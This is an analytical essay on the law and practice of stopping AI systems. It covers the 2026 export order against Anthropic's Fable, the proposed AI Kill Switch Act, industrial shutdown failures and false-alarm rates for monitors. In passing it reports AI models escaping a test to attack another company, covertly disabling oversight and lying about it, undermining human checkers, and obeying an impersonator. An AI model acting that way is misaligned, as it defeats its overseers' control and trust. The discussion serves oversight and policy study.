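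On 16 June, Bloomberg published the letter giving the order, although Perez describes the order as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One regulates exports for use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models had, and it applied to citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

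Both depend on there being an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable never receives the model, only its answers, which come from Anthropic's servers. The department has traditionally treated this kind of cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

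The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model, access to the model begins to look like a transfer of it. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form in which a computer runs a program, from the rule about foreign nationals, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the programmer's code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

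Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible, though he was writing before the letter became public. He suggested that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build equipment for cyberattacks. But the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. On balance, the legal basis for the order was weak. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on it.

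A government can get a developer to stop even when its legal power to order a stop is doubtful. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request in the same month, under protest and on the basis of voluntary agreements. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. A developer that expects an order may stop when asked, in which case no court considers whether the order would have been lawful.

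### Should a government have this power?

The main argument for a government power to stop AI systems is that the company running one bears only part of the harm it may do. Suppose that suspending a model for a week would cost its developer $10 million and its users another $20 million. If the model keeps running, there is a 1 per cent chance that it will help somebody cause $5 billion of damage that week, of which the developer would have to pay $200 million. The expected damage is $50 million, which is more than the $30 million total cost of a suspension. But the developer's expected share of the damage is only $2 million, so it would save money by leaving the model running rather than spending $10 million on a suspension. It may also sincerely believe that this is the right decision, since people tend to believe the estimates that suit them.

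Governments may also know things that a company doesn't, such as what a foreign intelligence service is trying to do with the company's product. They can act on several companies at once, which matters if a rival would soon offer the same dangerous capability. They already have the power to order a stop in other fields. The FAA, for example, did not need the airlines to agree that the 737 MAX was unsafe before grounding it.

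Even critics of the June order tend to accept that the government should have some power to stop a model. The commentator Zvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak, but he thinks the White House needs to be able to have such a model taken offline for a good reason, and should get some deference when it claims an emergency. Shortly before the order, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous.

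But officials have their own incentives. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for the cost of a needless suspension, would stop the model in the example even if the chance of damage were one in a thousand. The expected damage would then be $5 million, a sixth of what the suspension would cost everyone else. Officials may also have political motives. The Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and when the export order arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right. The administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the order came in a secret letter that gave no reasons.

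Courts can only partly restrain the power to order a stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department then withdrew the order and issued a new one with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the judge had blocked only the first order, not the department's power to issue another.

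I think governments should have some power to order a stop, because companies' incentives will not improve by themselves. The objections mostly concern how a legislature should write that power. An official would find it harder to settle a grudge if she had to publish her reasons within days, show that the model was worse than its competitors, and ask a court to extend the order beyond a fixed period. These safeguards would still have allowed a fast stop on 12 June, but they would have made it harder to keep a mistaken one in place for almost three weeks.

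### What AI laws provide

Few laws written for AI deal with stopping a system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again. The forty include private documents such as company policies, so seven in forty is not the proportion of laws that address stopping. No American instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, which helps explain why the government turned to export controls.

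The European Union's AI Act divides the four elements among different parties. Article 14(4)(e) provides the capacity by requiring the company that makes a high-risk system to build in a "stop" button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) places a duty on the organisation using the system. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who within an organisation may order the suspension, on what evidence, or what must happen before use resumes.

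Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before making the request, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. This power is closer to what Anthropic asked for than the June letter was, because the power and the penalties are in a published statute. It suits a model with a lasting defect better than an agent that is already emptying an account.

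Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but Perez finds that it operates only when a government agency requests it. Under Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, developers and providers must act quickly to repair, suspend or withdraw a system, and the authorities can require a suspension or withdrawal if necessary, but both provisions apply only after a serious incident.

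### Firms that judge their own triggers

Perez observes that the firm that the law regulates largely judges for itself when it must stop an AI agent. Under Article 26(5), for example, a bank that uses an AI system to assess loans has to suspend it only when the bank has reason to consider it a risk. The bank itself examines the complaints and decides whether they give it such a reason.

This arrangement has advantages because the firm sees the system's records first, understands them better than an official would, and can act within minutes. But every stop loses the firm business and may embarrass it. The incentives in the suspended-model example apply here too, except that people outside the firm may never learn there was a decision to make. The problem is worse if the AI system conceals its actions, because even an honest firm would then be judging from false evidence.

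A legislature can reduce the firm's discretion by defining a trigger that an outsider could check. Process plants do this by setting shutdown thresholds in advance, such as a temperature or pressure. No equivalent gauge exists for AI agents, but a law could at least require a suspension after listed events, such as an agent using a credential that nobody gave it. A firm could still dispute whether a listed event had happened, but not whether it warranted a suspension.

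### Two American bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be equally dangerous.

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. The federal bill would go further than SB 1047. The table compares SB 1047 with the sponsors' 13 July draft of the federal bill.

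| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have the capacity | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Companies that sell access to a system built with over $100 million of computing power and took at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What they must be able to do | Halt training and shut down every copy and modified version they control | Stop the model producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, or shut the system down |
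| Who may order a stop | The developer, though the state's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| After what event | Conditions that the developer sets out in its own safety plan | A "covered incident" |

SB 1047 would have guaranteed the capacity and left the trigger to the company. The federal bill takes the decision away from the company in an emergency, so most of its difficulty lies in the definition of a covered incident. Any of these would count:

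- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

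The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". An order triggered by deaths or damage can therefore only prevent further deaths or damage. Concealment and sabotage may be discovered before anyone is hurt, so these triggers could allow a stop in time. The last trigger is so broad that it might cover a customer service agent that starts recommending a competitor. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which offers some protection, but an official would still have wide discretion over what counts as an incident.

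Timing is another weakness, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule it could have waited until 4 August to tell the Secretary. Officials could learn of an incident in other ways, as they did from Amazon in June, but they could not count on it.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have applied to that attack, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, criticizes the bill for leaving out the incidents that alarmed lawmakers. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped it, and the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill sets no such condition for "other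 structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were still trying to do well in OpenAI's test when they broke into another company. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test.

The bill would probably not have authorised the order against Anthropic either. Fable had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused any known harm, and Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak by testing the model. Supporters of the order might see this as a gap in the bill, while critics of the order might see it as the bill's main strength.

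A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm its compliance to the Secretary, who must verify it. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request counts as denied if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, which is sensible in an emergency but means that a company must obey even a mistaken order while it waits for a decision.

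A company that ignores an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company whose system brings in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but one whose system brings in $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, could afford to pay. The bill also allows the Attorney General to sue, and a large company would probably fear a court order more than the fine.

The article in CyberScoop objects to requiring a shutdown capacity at all. It compares the capacity to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The article argues that attackers would look for the switch and that foreign governments would hesitate to rely on systems that Washington can turn off. The second point is persuasive, since foreign customers saw this happen in June. The comparison is weaker.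 Anthropic withdrew its models in an evening without any special device, because a company that runs a model on its own or rented servers can already cut off its users. The bill would mostly oblige companies to keep that ability. The new danger is that someone might impersonate the official who is entitled to call for a shutdown.

The bill was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Perez wrote in early October that Congress had still not enacted any federal system for stopping AI.

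### What companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing the dangers of their most capable models. Perez concludes that none of these frameworks commits the company to designing models that people can interrupt, or provides for halting a model that is already running. This is a serious omission, because without a law the companies' own policies are the only rules that apply when a model has to be stopped in the middle of the night.

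Other promises by the companies soften this conclusion a little. After the June order, Anthropic said that it would start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that someone was using to devastate a power grid. It is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. This commitment covers a model in use, but Anthropic did not promise that the protections would include withdrawing the model. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes is closer to a duty to stop. However, the rule arose from an incident in OpenAI's own tests, and it is a company expectation that staff answer for only to OpenAI.

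A customer or regulator reading these promises would not know which employee may take a model offline, or whether that person needs the chief executive's approval. Companies may well have settled this internally. Publishing it would take little effort, and an official would then know whom to call.

### Checking that a stop order is genuine

Whoever receives a stop order has to know that it comes from someone entitled to give it. One agent deleted its files and gave up its administrator rights when a stranger told it to. According to researchers quoted by Perez, it had judged who its owner was "primarily from the display name and conversational tone", so the stranger could take control of it just by giving it orders, which it obeyed.

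People can make the same mistake. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, an employee might receive a message in the Secretary's name, ordering the company to cut off all its users or face a fine of $20 million a day. A competitor, a blackmailer or a hostile government could have sent it. The problem is harder because genuine orders would be rare. Suppose a company receives one genuine order and 20 forgeries in a year, and its checks accept every genuine order and reject 95 per cent of the forgeries. On average, it will obey one forgery for every genuine order.

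The recipient of a stop order has to establish who sent it, whether that person has the power to give it, and whether it applies to this system now. Checking a digital signature can settle most of this within seconds, and a fresh random number from the recipient prevents an attacker from reusing an old order, as in Petrie's design for licensed chips. If the company and the government have not exchanged keys, an employee can at least call back on a number agreed in advance. For orders with very large effects, the company might require signatures from two officials, but one of them might be unreachable in time.

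Every check delays the stop, so it matters what the system does in the meantime. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 handled this well. A driver whose train set off a detonator, a small explosive charge clipped to the rail, had to stop at once, without asking who had put it there. If he then received no further signal, he had to treat that as a sign of danger. Guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction had the authority to place detonators. The railway could give so many people this authority because a needless halt usually caused only a delay.

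An agent's operator could let a wide range of people pause the agent's next actions for a few minutes while she checks whether they had good reason. A full shutdown, or any order to delete files or transfer control, would require proof of identity, so a stranger could cause only a short pause. An order to resume needs at least as strict a check, since an attacker who can forge one could undo a genuine stop.

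## Why stops go unused, and when stopping does harm

People sometimes fail to use a working stop mechanism that they can reach and are free to use. At other times they stop a system when doing so causes more damage than letting it run. Staff who oversee AI systems have to avoid both mistakes, and measures against one can make the other more likely.

### The escalator at Davis station

Anyone may stop an escalator in the Boston transit system by pressing a red button marked "STOP" at the top or bottom. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the foot of an escalator at Davis station, and the machinery caught his clothing and tightened it around his neck. The Albany Advertiser reports that surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past him. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after he fell.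 McCluskey died ten days later. Briefly News' *Why Is Nobody Helping?* reports that officials found no mechanical fault.

The commuters' indifference, which many people who saw the video blamed, is probably only part of the explanation. Perez notes that two riders pulled at McCluskey before moving on, so they apparently wanted to help but did not think of the button. He also cites a study of CCTV footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn, and some of the commuters may have thought McCluskey was drunk.

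The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that in June, passers-by pressed one when an escalator caught another person's clothing, and rescuers freed the person uninjured. On 31 July (the date given in Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA*, 2026), the same escalator at Davis caught a woman's clothing as she reached the bottom. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider ahead of her pressed the button and she escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

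The campaign may have made the difference, but two accidents are too few to show it. News coverage of McCluskey's death had also told riders about the button, and in July someone was standing right in front of the woman when she fell. Still, reminding people that a stop exists costs so little that the transit authority hardly needed better evidence to try it.

### Landings and the Deepwater Horizon

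Trained professionals also leave stops unused. An airliner's approach is "unstable" if, near the ground, the aircraft is still too fast, too high or out of line. Airline rules then require a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb and try again. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites found that pilots do this in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

These pilots know the rule and have full authority to follow it. But most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so a pilot who continues usually arrives on time and may come to think the rule is too strict. Going around takes extra fuel and time, and it is also risky because the crew must change the aircraft's speed, power and flaps close to the ground. Perez says the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

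The crew's delay on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had more to do with command. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up from the well beneath the rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig had an emergency disconnect button that should have made the seabed equipment cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig. Drilling fluid began spilling onto the deck at about 9:40 p.m., and the crew tried to control the flow by other means until the first explosion at about 9:49. A supervisor pressed the button at about 9:56.

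According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, the supervisor was at the panel on the bridge in those last minutes but said he needed permission. Somebody shouted that he could not disconnect without the approval of the offshore installation manager, who had just reached the bridge, dazed and partly blinded by the explosion. The manager shouted to go ahead. The US Coast Guard's investigation traced the confusion to a divided command. The manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain in an emergency. When the explosions began, nobody handed over command, and the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect.

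Eleven people died, and the rig did not disconnect. Investigators thought the explosions had probably already damaged the cables that carried the command, so the argument on the bridge may have made no difference. The crew would have had a better chance in the nine minutes before the first explosion, when disconnecting would have meant abandoning a well they still hoped to control.

### Which reasons apply to AI systems

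Staff who monitor AI systems may miss a danger because the systems almost never need them to step in. Perez cites research showing that people become less vigilant in these conditions. He also cites tests by Benton and colleagues in which AI models tried to undermine the people checking their work. The checkers became inattentive and trusting, which contributed as much to the models' success as the models' skill did. These tests are direct evidence about people overseeing AI, though the checkers were in an exercise and had little to lose.

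A person can also see an alarm and explain it away. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, warned the control room of high pressure in a pipe system. The operators blamed a familiar problem, water collecting in the pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026. They correctly traced suspicious network scans to a test, but knowing the source made it easier to miss what the scans meant, and they let the test continue.

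People tend to defer to machines even when the machine is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. This may be a greater problem with AI models than with older equipment, because a model, unlike a pressure gauge, can give its operator plausible reasons not to intervene. In experiments that Perez cites, some models covertly disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and denied it when questioned. People also sometimes overrule a machine that is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Training staff to distrust an AI system may therefore reduce missed stops but cause needless ones.

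People are likely to be confused about who is in command when several companies run parts of the same agent, and few AI laws specify who inside an organisation may order a halt. An engineer who has to work out mid-incident who can give that order is in much the same position as the supervisor on the rig.

There is little direct evidence on whether fear of blame keeps AI staff from stopping a system, but it plausibly does. People can easily tell who ordered a needless stop, while the harm from a missed one may have many causes and appear months later. Disruption also discourages stopping, because an engineer can see at once that a halt will ruin an expensive test or anger customers, whereas the danger is only a possibility. Knight Capital's staff, for example, tried to repair their trading router while it kept trading.

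Perez's review of recorded AI incidents suggests that unused stops are a real problem, since a stop was available in 340 of the 972 cases that nobody stopped. The records rarely show what the people involved were thinking, so we cannot tell how much each of these reasons contributed.

### Dependence

The longer an organisation relies on an AI system, the more disruptive it is to stop it. Suppose an insurer employs 12 people who each process 50 claims a day. It brings in an AI system that can process all 600 and, over the next year, cuts the staff to three, who handle difficult cases. Stopping the system in the first week would have been a nuisance. After a year, the three staff can process only 150 claims a day, so a ten-day stop would leave 4,500 customers waiting. A manager with some evidence that the system treats certain claimants unfairly then has a strong reason to wait for more evidence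 before stopping it.

The companies quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* expect this to be a common difficulty. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that workflows built on a model could be disrupted overnight if it became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men work for companies that sell security products, but users of Anthropic's Fable did lose the model in a single evening in June.

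Few organisations seem ready to stop their own AI agents. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, published in July 2026 by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. An organisation that has never tried a shutdown does not know what else would stop working, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

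### Why a chemical plant must stop in sequence

The best argument for hesitating is that some systems are dangerous to stop. Suppose a chemical reactor contains two liquids that give off heat as they react, while a pump circulates cooling water around them. If someone cuts all the power, the pump stops but the liquids keep reacting. As they get hotter, they react faster and release more heat, and the vessel may burst.

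The operators should first close the valve that feeds in the chemicals. They should keep the stirrer and the cooling pump running until the reaction has died down, then lower the pressure before switching off the pump. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Engineers design the sequence in advance and build much of it into an automatic system of sensors and valves. Commonly, a valve needs power or a signal to stay in its running position, so if either fails, it moves to its safe position by itself. The safe position is closed for the valve that feeds the reactor and open for the one that supplies cooling water.

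Stopping abruptly can be dangerous, so when an American court orders a workplace to stop an operation that puts people in imminent danger, it must let the employer do so "in a safe and orderly manner". Machinery standards likewise distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

### Chernobyl's shutdown button

At Chernobyl in 1986, pressing the shutdown button briefly increased the reactor's power. Its control rods absorbed neutrons, the particles that sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so lowering the rods into the core should have slowed the reaction. But each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. In this type of reactor, graphite helped the reaction along, while water absorbed some of the neutrons.

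When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with about a metre of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up. The absorbing part followed, but a rod took 18 to 20 seconds to go all the way in.

Usually, enough rods were already partly lowered to make this effect unimportant. On the night of 26 April, the reactor was running at very low power for a test, and a by-product of the earlier reaction was absorbing many of its neutrons. To keep the reactor running, the operators had raised almost all the rods. When they pressed the button at 1:23:40 a.m., nearly all the rods started down together, and within seconds a surge of power destroyed the reactor.

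Boiling also contributed to the accident by increasing the reactor's power, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. But the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded in 1992 that pressing the button may well have been decisive. Engineers had seen a shutdown button increase a reactor's power at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody had corrected the design at Chernobyl.

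The stop at Chernobyl was safe in ordinary conditions but dangerous in the unusual ones in which operators used it. An AI system's stop could have a similar weakness. If a company has only halted its payment agent on quiet afternoons, it may not know what happens when the agent halts halfway through 10,000 salary payments.

### What a safe state would require

A safe state is one in which a halted system, and whatever depended on it, causes no further harm, so stopping a system does not by itself make it safe. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed.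 The air slowly leaked from the brakes, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define the term. Which state is safe depends on what the system does.

An AI system in a hospital might control the flow of a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. If halting the system also stops the pump, the patient may die within minutes. If the pump continues at the last rate the system chose, the patient may keep receiving the wrong dose that prompted the halt. A safer design would return the pump to a rate that a doctor had approved in advance and sound an alarm. But the patient's needs change, so this rate will be safe only for a while, and a nurse who can adjust the pump by hand must arrive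 before it becomes unsafe. Stopping the system safely therefore depends on having a nurse available, and a ward that has cut its night staff because the system works so well may not have one.

An AI system that screens scans for signs of a stroke is easier to halt, because the scans can go to doctors instead. But the doctors need to know which cases are most urgent, and to recheck the scans the system recently marked as normal.

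In payments, a halt must not leave money taken from one account but never added to another. The bank should complete or cancel each transfer already under way, hold the rest, and record what it did with each. If the system screens card payments for fraud, the bank also has to decide what happens to new payments. Approving them all would let fraud through, and declining them all would leave customers unable to buy food. A simple rule might approve small payments and hold large ones until a person can review them. Some fraud would still get through, but the best available "safe" state may be one that does less harm than the alternatives.

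An electricity grid is harder still, because supply has to match demand from second to second. If an AI system that sets the output of power stations halts, the stations can hold their last settings for a short time, but a simpler automatic controller or a human operator has to take over before demand changes too much. Shutting down the stations as well would cause a blackout, and restarting a grid can take many hours. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to consider this kind of disruption before a full shutdown.

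In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, harm continues after an AI agent is successfully stopped. The agent allocates a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the plants that supply most of the drinking water. Someone stops the agent, but the plants take days to recover and the population has no other supply. Such a loss of water is realistic. In early September 2026, a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. A safe state for such an agent would need stored water as well as working software.

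### Attacks on the stop itself

A stop mechanism is a target for attackers, because disabling it removes a protection and triggering it may shut down the system it protects. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, the software was discovered only because it accidentally caused a shutdown.

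If the attackers had avoided that mistake, the plant could have kept running with its protection compromised, and its operators might have learned of this only in an emergency. The plant also shut down because it was well designed, with controllers that responded to a fault by moving the process to a safe state. But that design lets an attacker who can cause a fault stop the plant. This is usually a good trade for a chemical plant, since losing money to an unexpected shutdown is better than risking a deadly explosion. Stopping the drug pump can also kill, so the hospital can't simply make every fault stop the treatment.

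An organisation can reduce both risks by using the same separation that keeps a stop mechanism out of an AI agent's control, and by regularly checking that nobody has altered the mechanism.

A wrongful stop is one made without good reason or by someone not entitled to make it. If the button is in public, it takes no technical skill. Washington's transit authority used to avoid publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 deliberate misuses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes per misuse. These delays are annoying, but they are worth accepting to keep an alarm within every passenger's reach.

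### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Most wrongful stops of AI systems would probably come from honest mistakes. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, where a run means one task carried out by an agent. A detector catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million runs, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 are safe, but it flags 9,999 of those. The probability that an alarm is real is

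99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 in 102. The detector is accurate, but safe runs are so common that its rare mistakes about them far outnumber its successes.

A company with 10,000 runs a day would get about 101 alarms a day, only one of them real. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 17 hours. Staff who have dismissed a hundred alarms in a day are likely to dismiss the next one too, or to silence them all. A technician from the Deepwater Horizon told investigators that the rig's managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

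The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common danger is. If 1 run in 100 were dangerous, half of the same detector's alarms would be real. This is a reason to be careful with results from tests with many dangerous runs. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test of their monitor, more than half of the runs ended in a violation, and nine in ten alarms were correct. If the monitor kept the same error rates but only 1 run in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1 in 1,250 of its alarms would be real.

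A second detector can help by rechecking every flagged run. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about half of the remaining alarms will be real, and the two together will still catch 98 per cent of dangerous runs. In practice, two detectors will often make mistakes on the same runs, so the improvement will be smaller.

A 1 per cent chance of danger may still justify a stop, depending on what the stop costs, because danger is about a hundred times more likely after an alarm than before it. If stopping would always prevent the harm, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile when the harm from a dangerous run is more than 102 times the cost of a stop. The table gives some invented costs.

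| Response to every alarm | Cost of each response | Worthwhile if a dangerous run would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the agent's next action for ten minutes | £5 | £510 |
| Halt the agent until someone has reviewed its work | £200 | £20,400 |
| Shut down the whole service for a day | £50,000 | £5.1 million |

A company should ignore most of its alarms if it can only respond by shutting down the whole service, but it can reasonably respond to all of them if it can also pause a single action.

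### Smaller stops

Many objections to stopping therefore apply mainly to large stops that are hard to undo. An operator can often begin with a stop that affects only the suspicious activity and can be reversed within minutes, then extend it if the evidence becomes more worrying. Modern passenger alarms on trains work similarly. If someone uses the alarm at a platform, it applies the brakes. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to stop, because passengers can usually leave more safely at a platform than in a tunnel.

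A smaller stop can fail if the person who asked for it thinks nothing has happened. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled an Underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. An AI service that lets customers or junior staff raise an alarm should confirm at once that someone has received it, or they may look for a more drastic way to stop the system.

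Smaller stops also help little when a single action does all the harm, unless they hold that action before it happens. They may be unwise against an agent that is trying to escape, because holding one action could alert it that it has been noticed while leaving its other connections open. It may be safer to cut off everything at once, despite the disruption. Some stops are reversible for the operator but not for the people affected. A hospital can switch its system back on after an hour, but this does not help a patient who needed treatment in that hour.

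### Prepared fallbacks

Having a fallback, or another way to do the work, reduces the harm a stop can cause and removes one of the main reasons to avoid stopping. Guccione advises organisations to list where they use AI models in critical processes, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems are connected to them. They can then plan a fallback for the most important processes. The plan should also cover who may begin the shutdown, in what order to stop things, and how long the fallback can last.

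Barlet recommends having alternative models so that an organisation does not depend on one provider. This helps when a provider fails or withdraws its model, but if the agent program itself is dangerous, switching models can keep it running. A person should therefore check which part is at fault before deciding whether to switch. For the most dangerous failures, a fallback that uses no AI is better because it is unlikely to have the same fault.

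Such fallbacks cost money and deteriorate. The insurer in the earlier example could keep more staff, but it brought in the AI system partly to employ fewer. Those who stay will get slower at work they no longer do, so they need regular practice. Some organisations won't pay for the extra staff and practice unless the law requires it. A service that exists only because of AI, such as one that monitors more patients than human staff could, may have no adequate fallback.

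### Protecting people who stop in good faith

An employee who stops an agent at every alarm from the detector above will do so needlessly 101 times out of 102, even when her employer is right to want those stops. If the employer disciplines her for needless stops, she will learn to wait. In some industries, every employee has the authority to stop work that seems unsafe, and the same could apply to AI. The employer would judge a stop by what the employee knew when she made it, and promise not to punish her if she had reasonable grounds.

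Someone with the authority to stop the system should still answer for malicious or reckless stops, and for ignoring a clear danger. Otherwise a disgruntled employee could shut down the service repeatedly, and the company would soon take that authority away from everyone. London's "reasonable cause" rule for emergency alarms makes a similar distinction.

The employer has to keep this promise when a mistaken stop has been expensive, because other staff will be watching then. The promise may also need to cover contractors, who can lose their next contract without any formal punishment. It doesn't help customers harmed by a mistaken stop, so the company should decide in advance how to compensate them. It probably wouldn't have helped McCluskey either, because the riders who pulled at his clothing seem to have overlooked the button rather than feared the consequences of pressing it. At Chernobyl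 the operators did press the button, and only a different control rod design could have made that safe.

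## What recorded AI incidents show about stopping

A single accident can show how a stop fails, but not how often stops fail. Perez tried to measure the frequency by analysing 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. In the version of his paper dated 4 October 2026, he reports that nothing stopped the system in about four out of five incidents.

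### How the study worked

The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used a May 2026 copy containing 1,480 incidents. He used 80 of them to develop his rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each applied the rules to the other 1,400 without access to the other's answers.

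The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop was feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. When the models' answers differed, he decided some cases himself and settled others with six fixed rules. In the remaining cases he chose the answer less favourable to his argument. For example, if only one of the two models recorded a stop, he counted it as a stop.

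He had four hypotheses:

- most incidents would have no stop;
- the means of stopping would more often be missing than unused;
- the missing element would more often be legal than technical;
- incidents involving agents would be rare, especially physically catastrophic ones.

Perez fixed the classification rules before the two models began classifying incidents. He registered the hypotheses and his procedure for resolving the models' disagreements before applying that procedure to the whole set. Registration makes it harder for a researcher to adjust predictions to fit the results, but it offers less protection here than usual because Perez registered the study after both models had finished and he had reviewed their disagreements on 200 incidents. He says this review influenced the procedure but not the findings.

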